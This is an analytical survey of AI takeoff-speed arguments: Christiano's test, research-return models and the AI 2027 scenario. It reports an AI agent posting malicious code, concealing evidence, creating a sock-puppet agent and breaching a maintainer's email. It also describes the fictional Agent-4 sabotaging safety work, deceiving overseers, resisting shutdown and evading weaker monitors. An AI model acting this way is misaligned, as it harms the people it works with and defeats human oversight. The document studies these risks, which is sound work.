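*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most thorough philosophical attack on the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplied it.

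Some of his reasons are familiar: good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up the rest, and hardware eventually hits physical limits. He added that large improvements in computers have often brought much smaller improvements in what they achieve. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, for instance, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce roughly steady gains in performance. If intelligence behaves like this, even exponential improvement in hardware or software might make AI smarter only at a constant rate.

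The last point is weaker than it looks, because it also depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A player who gains 400 points every few years improves steadily by rating, but the player's odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Whether that counts as slow progress depends on which measure matters to the reader, and someone who has to compete with the machine will probably care more about the odds.

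A broader answer to Thorstad is that fast progress doesn't require the leap in intelligence he doubts. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Suppose each advance in a field takes twice as much research effort as the last. A human workforce growing at 4% a year needs about 18 years to double. If the AI workforce grows tenfold a year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate for effective compute, it doubles in less than four months. The AI workforce would therefore make advances about 60 times as fast, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

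This reply is limited because much of the tenfold growth comes from investors buying more chips, and it could end when they stop buying. Extra researchers also don't help much if everyone is waiting for the same experiment to finish. The reply does show that the world could change extremely quickly even if Thorstad is right about the singularity hypothesis. His complaint that advocates assumed the growth they needed to prove still seems right for the literature he was criticising.

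### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, wanted a definition of "slow" that both sides could check. In a widely read essay, he proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

A world that passed Christiano's test for slowness would still have the fastest economic growth in history. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. The four-year doubling in his test requires growth of about 19% a year.

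In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) mainly argues that it's usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Someone will therefore build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI first, and this version would already transform the economy and provide almost as much military power. Likewise, before anyone has an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will have one that is mediocre at it. The great one will then arrive in a world that mediocre ones have already sped up, so it will have less of an advantage over its rivals.

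Christiano also responded to the example of human evolution. Evolution did not select for skill at science and technology, so a large improvement in those abilities could go unrealized for a long time and then arise by chance. AI companies are always trying to build useful systems, so if a small change to today's AI would make it vastly more useful, somebody has probably already looked for it.

Economic history seems mostly to fit Christiano's test. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. One candidate was the 300 years after 1300, but Kokotajlo judged that it did not technically qualify. Estimates of medieval output are very rough. Christiano was not certain that AI would follow the pattern, and later put the chance that it would fail his test at about 30%.

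The best reply is that weaker systems will come first but won't show up in world output. A company can finish a better model in months, but its customers may need years to reorganise their work around it, and regulators may not let them. If AI is improving quickly, each model may be replaced by a slightly better one after only a few months. AI could then become powerful enough to escape human control while the economic figures still look fairly normal. Critics of the test have argued that this should be expected, since taking power doesn't require economic growth first.

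I think this reply succeeds against the test but only partly against Christiano's underlying argument.

Weaker systems can warn people and narrow a leader's advantage without changing world output. There is some evidence of a gap between ability and output, though. In November 2026 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing when METR, a group that measures AI abilities, had reported that the pace of AI progress had doubled.

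### Why a gradual takeoff could still end badly

A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still surprise nearly everyone. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI's output rises from the same as humans' to three times as much. Four years before that year begins, AI's output is only about 1% of humans'. Leaving aside ordinary growth, the world economy then grows by 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in successive years. This just about passes the test, but a government that waited for 20% growth before acting would have very little time left.

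People could also lose control without any surprise, through steps that are each gradual and profitable. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compared AI systems to employees who are given more and more work. An employer who catches an employee stealing can normally hire someone else. But if people have handed most of the world's work to 100 billion AI workers, those workers may have taken over the machinery that people would use to replace them. By then, AIs that didn't want the change reversed would be doing almost everything in the world.

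Many people find gradualism comforting. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect human-level AI soon, but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. A long delay would help if people used it to make AI safer, but much less if they used it to hand more work over to AI.

Christiano has become much more pessimistic. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and that people would be as unable to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

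One of his reasons has little to do with takeoff speed. Developers train AI to get high scores, which is different from training it to help people, and AI systems are learning to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his example, from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

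Christiano no longer assumes that the takeoff will be gradual. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and a risk of takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his main short-term worry is that automating AI research will rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the work going into AI. The probabilities are personal judgements, and he said he was not speaking for the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he had recently joined.

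Recent results in mathematics did a lot to change his mind. He pointed to hundreds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In his second lecture he said that AI progress had sped up over the past year and that recursive self-improvement "could cause rapid acceleration". He asked what would happen if machine learning research, which resembles mathematics in many ways, saw a similar surge. He acknowledged that machine learning research is "messier" and depends more on compute (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). A proof can be tested without a training run, so the comparison may overstate how quickly AI research could speed up.

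The dispute has narrowed since 2008, at least among people who follow AI closely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil estimated a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that, on either estimate, the world needed a plan and didn't have one.

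## Economic models of the feedback loop, 2023 to 2025

In the 2020s a few economists and AI forecasters tried to quantify what Bostrom had called recalcitrance. They used an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain how research raises a whole economy's productivity. Their work reduces much of the dispute to one number, the return to research *r*, which people can try to estimate from past data.

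### How the equation gives a condition

For AI, the equation describes how much algorithmic efficiency researchers add in a month or a year:

new efficiency = constant × effort^*λ* × efficiency^(1 − *β*)

Effort is the amount of research, which people often measure by counting researchers. The exponent *λ* accounts for duplicated work. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because many of them work on the same ideas.

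The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, a team of constant size improves efficiency by the same percentage every month. If it is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles. AI researchers have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, and can't make them again.

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. The number of AI researchers, and so the effort, is then proportional to efficiency, and the equation becomes:

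new efficiency = constant × efficiency^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Dividing both sides by efficiency gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to efficiency^(*λ* − *β*). The return to research is *r* = *λ*/*β*, so growth speeds up as efficiency rises when *r* is above 1 and slows down when *r* is below 1.

People can estimate this ratio before AI has automated anything because it also appears in the history of human research. When effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time, the equation holds only if efficiency grows *r* times as fast as effort. For example, if the number of researchers in a field doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, *r* is 2.

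### Why the size of *r* matters

Suppose *λ* is 1, AI takes over all the research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings completed in the first year | Doublings completed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
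| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6 | No limit after 13.7 months |

At an *r* of 1.2, progress accelerates and the formula gives infinity after about three years. The first year brings three doublings, an eightfold gain, which is the same as at an *r* of 1. At an *r* of 2, the first year brings six doublings, a 64-fold gain. Both cases count as explosions, but a government would have much less time to react at an *r* of 2, so the size of *r* matters as much as whether it exceeds 1.

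Duplicated work slows progress further. If *r* is 2 but *λ* is only 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the first year again brings only three doublings. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, uses an *r* of about 1.25 and a *λ* of 0.4. With those values and a fixed supply of chips, each doubling would be only about 5% shorter than the last. If the first doubling took four months, the formula would reach infinity after more than six years.

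The starting speed also matters, and it may be much faster than four months. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. They guessed that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two, because the chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

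If the first doubling takes one month, even an *r* of 0.7 gives five doublings in about 300 days, a 32-fold gain. This would technically be a fizzle, but Eth and Davidson compare it to a year of recent progress from chips and software combined, and it would come when AI could already do all AI research. They also warn that the first such AI might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the initial burst would be smaller.

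### Davidson's compute-centric model

The simple equation assumes that AI takes over all the research at once. Davidson had already tried to model a more gradual transition in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In this model, the share of human cognitive work that AI can do rises with effective training compute. As the share grows, investors buy more chips, and AI does more of the research on chips and algorithms.

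Davidson used the model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. His central estimate was about three years, which is fast by the standards of economic history but far slower than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky described.

The answer depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs for the last tasks than for the first 20%, and Davidson had to guess this. If the gap is small, ordinary growth in spending closes it quickly, even with a weak feedback loop. The model also needs a figure for how well automated tasks can make up for those that AI can't yet do. There was no good evidence on this from AI laboratories, so models of this type have used estimates of how well machines replace workers across the economy.

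### What the past suggests about *r*

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho made the most careful early attempt to measure *r* for software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program updated constantly since 2013. They measured efficiency by how much less computing a newer version needed to play as well as an older one, and effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a margin of error large enough that the true value could be slightly above 1.

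The estimate of *r* for chess also depends heavily on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, nearly three times the other estimate. This method works only when both have grown steadily for long enough, but Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. Any estimate of *r* that comes from dividing two growth rates may be unreliable for the same reason.

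For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. Some of these rates were very rough. For SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, they combined the traditional two-year doubling time for computer hardware with another team's finding that better software had helped at least as much as better hardware.

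*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several estimates side by side, including two sets from 2025, one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and the other by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Field | Who estimated it | Central *r* | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
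| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central figures are above 1, but six of the eight ranges include 1. The figure for language models is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion today, and its whole range is above 1. This is evidence for acceleration, but it comes from years when researchers were also getting far more compute.

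Eth and Davidson relied mainly on Erdil and colleagues' estimate of *r* for computer vision, but argued that the true *r* for AI software was probably higher. They thought it might be up to twice as high because the gains from better training methods multiply with those from other improvements, such as better tools or faster models. New abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess was between 1 and 4, which they then cut to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers would have no new chips for experiments in a software-only explosion.

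These adjustments are judgements, and they matter more than the measurements. In the four-month example, an *r* of 0.5 gives two doublings in the first year and an *r* of 2 gives six. Eth and Davidson concluded that a software explosion was "at least decently likely" but that nobody could be confident either way, which seems about as strong a conclusion as the data support.

Some of the uncertainty comes from deciding what to count as research. Erdil and colleagues estimated an *r* of about 0.25 from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy, but could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The number of researchers and productivity had risen together so closely that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for separating *λ* from *β*. They thought a similar criticism applied to the other fields in Bloom's study, so the evidence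 for steeply diminishing returns is also weaker than people often suppose.

Most of these studies also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on how efficiently it can run a trained model. Both kinds of efficiency have probably improved at similar rates, but nobody has shown that they must.

Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the equation adds up researchers as if they were interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one. If research needs judgement that no number of copies can supply, cheaper copies won't keep progress accelerating, even when *r* is above 1.

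### How big the explosion might be

The value of *r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to how much software can improve on a fixed set of chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden therefore asked how far and how fast a software explosion would go before it reached that limit. They simulated progress for many random combinations of the initial speed-up from automation, the value of *r* and the distance to the limit.

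Their overall guess was a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from chips and software combined. The simulated AI would have to match that progress with software alone.

Genewein and colleagues estimate tenfold growth a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes four months, a year produces fewer than ten. Fitting ten doublings into a year requires a large initial speed-up or an *r* well above the central estimates. The forecast therefore depends a good deal on how many capable AI researchers a company could run on the first day, which we can't learn from history.

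The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Davidson asked various people how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and had them guess the size of the gains. When a critic said the resulting range was too narrow, Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty was much greater and that it would be fair to give more weight to very dramatic explosions. But a higher ceiling makes little difference if *r* is below 1, because progress would slow down long before reaching it.

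### Could a shortage of compute stop the loop?

The compute available for experiments grew while researchers were improving their algorithms, so all the estimates of *r* may credit researchers with some progress that came from the added compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson called this problem one of the strongest objections to a software explosion.

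How serious this bottleneck is depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress, just as a restaurant with one oven gains very little from hiring its hundredth cook.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion with fixed chips.

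- If *σ* is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, *r* above 1.
- If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* has to be higher. For example, if compute and labour count equally in research, it must be above 2.
- If *σ* is below 1, more AI researchers cannot sustain an explosion unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case human researchers could have started one by themselves, and Whitfill and Wu found this fairly implausible.

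They then tried to estimate *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek split their spending between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, the price of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by shifting their spending strongly towards compute, that would suggest compute can replace labour.

This approach gave a *σ* of 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily and a software explosion remains possible. But raw compute may be the wrong measure, because bigger models may need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version that counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. These experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet companies have kept paying for them. This version gave a *σ* of −0.10. A negative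 value is impossible in theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

So the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu did not claim to know which version was right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so reversed it.

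The second version has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Under this assumption, a company can run the same number of full-sized experiments every year, and they warned that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if that number had changed. Epoch AI's 10% figure for OpenAI's final training runs that year suggests a very different ratio, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of training.

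#### Replies to the objection

Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a new method let a laptop train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that level. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, but not if each experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's newest model. The company will use the better algorithm to make that model more capable, so a full-sized experiment will still take as many chips as before.

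Researchers may not need full-sized experiments, though. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also waste fewer experiments by finding bugs beforehand and stopping a run once its result was clear. They could work more on improvements that need little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. In Whitfill and Wu's calculation, a one-time improvement in learning from small experiments doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at it.

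Even if compute eventually limits research, research might become much faster first. Suppose labour and compute matter equally today, and a company adds unlimited AI researchers while its number of chips stays fixed. If *σ* is 0.5, research effort can at most double. If it is 0.71, effort can rise almost sixfold, and if it is 0.83, 32-fold. None of these increases would produce an endless explosion, but a 32-fold rise could still produce years of progress in a few months.

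These ceilings also depend on the starting point. A company with today's chips and a single slow researcher would obviously have too few researchers for its chips. If someone assumed that labour and compute mattered equally there, a *σ* of 0.5 would imply that adding a thousand excellent researchers could at most double its progress, which is absurd. Real AI companies may also be short of researchers, since their compute has grown much faster than their staff. If so, automated researchers would help more than the standard calculation implies.

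#### Gains that depend on scale

Work by Hans Gundlach and others in 2025 strengthens the compute objection. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it puts the yearly improvement in pre-training algorithms at a factor of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 58 and the second by about 9,500.

The difference arises because some methods work better in larger models. One example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows as companies train larger models, which looks like algorithmic progress even if nobody has had a new idea. With a fixed number of chips, this kind of progress would largely stop.

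Small experiments might also miss methods that work well only in very large models, so experimenting on small models may save less compute than hoped. An automated laboratory could still use its existing chips to test some ideas on very large models. Gundlach's results are a reason to lower estimates of *r* for a software-only explosion, but they don't show that *r* would fall below 1.

More spending records may not show whether research labor can replace compute, because staff, compute and model size have all grown together. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needed experiments. A company could, for instance, give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their discoveries, or add AI researchers to one team while keeping its compute the same. Such experiments would test the question much more directly, and the company could run them before automating all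 of its research.

#### Training time and data

Training each new model can take months, which might slow the loop even if ideas were plentiful. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, it could train a model in a third of the time and use ten times as much effective compute. If the first run took two months and each later one took four-fifths as long as the last, all the runs together would take at most ten months. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. This seems right as long as efficiency keeps improving quickly, but a company that wants the most capable model will be tempted to keep its training runs long.

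Data could also run short. The best counterargument is that most algorithmic progress so far has helped models learn more from the same data, according to a 2024 study by Ho and others that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If that continues, better algorithms would ease a data shortage as well as a compute shortage. A data shortage might still slow AI's progress on practical work whose results are hard to check, even as AI improved quickly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can measure the result.

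### When AI revenue buys more chips

A company whose AI was improving quickly would probably keep buying chips. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek developed a model in 2026 that includes this feedback. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* had already explained the reasoning without equations, drawing on Halperin and Houlden's mathematics.

The model treats AI progress as a network of feedback loops. Alongside the software loop, more capable AI raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. The model combines these loops in a grid that shows how much a 1% increase in each input speeds up the accumulation of every other. Progress accelerates if the grid's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

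In Cunningham and colleagues' version, this amounts to adding up the strength of three loops. The first is the software loop, whose strength is *r* in the simplest case. The second runs through chips and data for training, and the third through chips for research. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and each of the others has a strength of 0.2. None of them could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they come to 1.1, so progress speeds up. An *r* below 1 therefore doesn't rule out an explosion once income from AI can pay for its chips. The compute bottleneck would also ease, because the supply of chips would no longer be fixed.

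The same equations can describe the world economy or a single company that spends its revenue on chips. The feedback loop is easier to start in a single company, because one buyer can get more chips without raising the price much. If all the leading companies try this at once, they will mostly bid up chip prices until manufacturers can expand production.

Estimating the combined strength is harder than estimating *r*, because it requires five more quantities, including how much output rises when AI improves. The loops through the economy would also be slower than the software loop, since people have to build factories and power stations. That is one reason Cunningham and colleagues left them out of their 2026 calibration.

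## Dated scenarios of takeoff and lost control, 2024 to 2025

Estimates of *r* help to show whether AI progress would speed up, but not when. In 2024 and 2025 two former OpenAI researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, published dated scenarios. Both thought AI could take over AI research in about 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every kind of thinking, would follow roughly a year later.

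### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. He launched an investment fund alongside it, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

The forecast extends past trends. According to *Situational Awareness* (2024), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's abstract for a talk that September, training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2, and so does algorithmic efficiency. Together, they multiply to tenfold growth a year. Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can use a computer. He thought similar trends had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to a smart high-schooler (GPT-4) in four years. In his view, another jump of that size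 would make artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

Companies could then run hundreds of millions of these systems as AI researchers, and Aschenbrenner argued that they might make a decade of algorithmic progress in about a year. At the rate he used, a decade of progress makes algorithms 100,000 times more efficient, so making that progress in a year would mean doubling efficiency about every three weeks. He thought a shortage of compute for experiments was the most important obstacle, but that progress could still be ten times faster despite it.

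The trends in compute and algorithms were real, and they have mostly continued. The school-age scale is much less reliable, because GPT-4 knew more law than most lawyers but couldn't manage a week-long project that a teenager could. Without a better scale, it's hard to say where on the graph an automated researcher would fall.

Aschenbrenner thought people could solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, but could easily fail if they had to do it during an intelligence explosion. He wanted the United States to keep a large enough lead over China that it could give up some of that lead to work on safety.

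### The timetable in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a much more detailed story, almost month by month, about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The scenario's main measure of speed is a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

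| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps human researchers, mainly with code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly matches the best people at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Does all the coding ("superhuman coder") | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | Does all the research ("superhuman AI researcher") | 25 |
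| September 2027 | Beats any human researcher, even as a single copy | 50 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | Not given |

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which the scenario treats as about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

*AI 2027* does allow for bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a better system and is desperately short of compute for experiments. Someone who thinks compute will be scarce therefore need not reject the whole scenario, but may think its 50-fold speedup is far too high.

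### Where the nine months come from

The scenario goes from the superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated this by guessing how long people would need for each step without AI's help or extra chips, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Human time needed, central guess | Multiplier at the start | Multiplier at the end |
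|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 | 25 |
| To an AI vastly better than the best human researcher | 19 years | 25 | 250 |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 | 2,000 |

In the middle row, nineteen years of human work would take nine months at a multiplier of 25 and four weeks at a multiplier of 250. Because the multiplier rises during the step, the step takes about four months.

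The table assumes that each step needs about five times as much human work as the last. An explosion still happens because the multiplier rises at least as fast. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the last two steps would take about four and a half years.

There isn't much evidence for these multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide which ones to run. They therefore guessed a multiplier of 5 for research as a whole. The 25 came mostly from surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The estimates of how long each step would take humans are even less certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range was 2.3 to 380 years for the middle step and 2.4 to a million years for the last. At the same multipliers, 380 years of work would take about six years.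 Their 80% range for superintelligence, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

They later added in a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition because there wasn't enough evidence to avoid it. So the nine-month path is a fairly fast one among a huge number they considered possible. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would go more slowly about four times out of five.

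### How OpenBrain loses control

OpenBrain first loses the ability to keep up with its own AI systems. By June 2027 most of its staff can't contribute anything useful, and the best researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress. People need several days to check what the latest system, Agent-3, does in one. OpenBrain therefore uses an older, weaker system to help monitor Agent-3, and later uses Agent-3 to monitor the more capable Agent-4.

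This is the best-argued part of the scenario. It follows almost directly from the speed and volume of the work, and human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by 2026. But the scenario also makes oversight harder by assuming that Agent-3 and Agent-4 stop reasoning in English and instead use long lists of numbers that people can't read. According to "AI 2027", no leading company was known to have built its best models this way when the scenario was published. "AI 2027" also conceded that if the first automated researchers still reasoned mostly in readable English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

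Agent-4 is also misaligned, which AI 2027 attributes to its training. That training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it rewards honesty only where the graders can tell a true answer from one that merely looks true. A system trained like this could easily learn to look honest. Agent-4's goals and plans are much more speculative. It wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to OpenBrain. AI 2027 acknowledges that researchers disagree about what goals such a system would have, and says that it describes one possibility to keep the story concrete.

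OpenBrain does find signs of trouble. Adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to sabotage the work. Tools that look inside the network suggest that it's often thinking about deception and takeover, though they also give false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Others at the company reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

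With a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain gives up about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress if it spends a month on safety tests. That is a strong reason not to stop on ambiguous evidence. But the close race is also an assumption of the scenario, in which China has merged its AI projects and stolen the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model. OpenBrain could stop much more easily if its nearest rival were a year behind.

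The scenario then splits in two. If OpenBrain races on, humans may be extinct by 2030, as Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* notes. If it slows down, people keep control of AI, but Alexander wrote that power would probably end up with a few dozen executives and government officials.

### A version without a timetable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They gave no date for superintelligence, arguing that it's often easier to predict an outcome than how or when it will happen. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

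Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train AI without designing what it wants. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced descendants who invented sweeteners with no energy in them. They expect training to give AI similarly strange preferences, which would show up only when it became capable enough to act on them. They then follow the Singularity Institute's older argument that an AI indifferent to people would take the resources people need. They think an intelligence explosion is possible, but their argument doesn't depend on one.

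Speed does matter to their claim that people get only one attempt, though. They argue that methods that worked on AI too weak to take over may fail on the first AI strong enough to do so. Such a failure is most likely after a sudden jump in capability. If capability rises slowly, the claim depends largely on an AI being able to hide its intentions through years of testing.

### What forecasters made of it

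In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. It asked them whether growth in effective compute would speed up threefold, with as much growth in some two-year period before 2029 as in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

The experts' median was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. *AI 2027* would easily meet this condition. In its September 2027, algorithms improve 50 times as fast as usual while compute grows normally. At that pace, OpenBrain would make six years of progress in about three months.

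METR also asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5%. Assuming success at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, since many forecasters already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters still doubted it.

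The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen to the rest of the world. They considered four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume even a tenfold acceleration, but the estimates still differed widely. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder such events.

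With only eighteen participants, the study can't settle much, and METR warned that the experts weren't representative of their field. But the study suggests that much of the disagreement is about what fast AI research would do outside the laboratory.

### AI as normal technology

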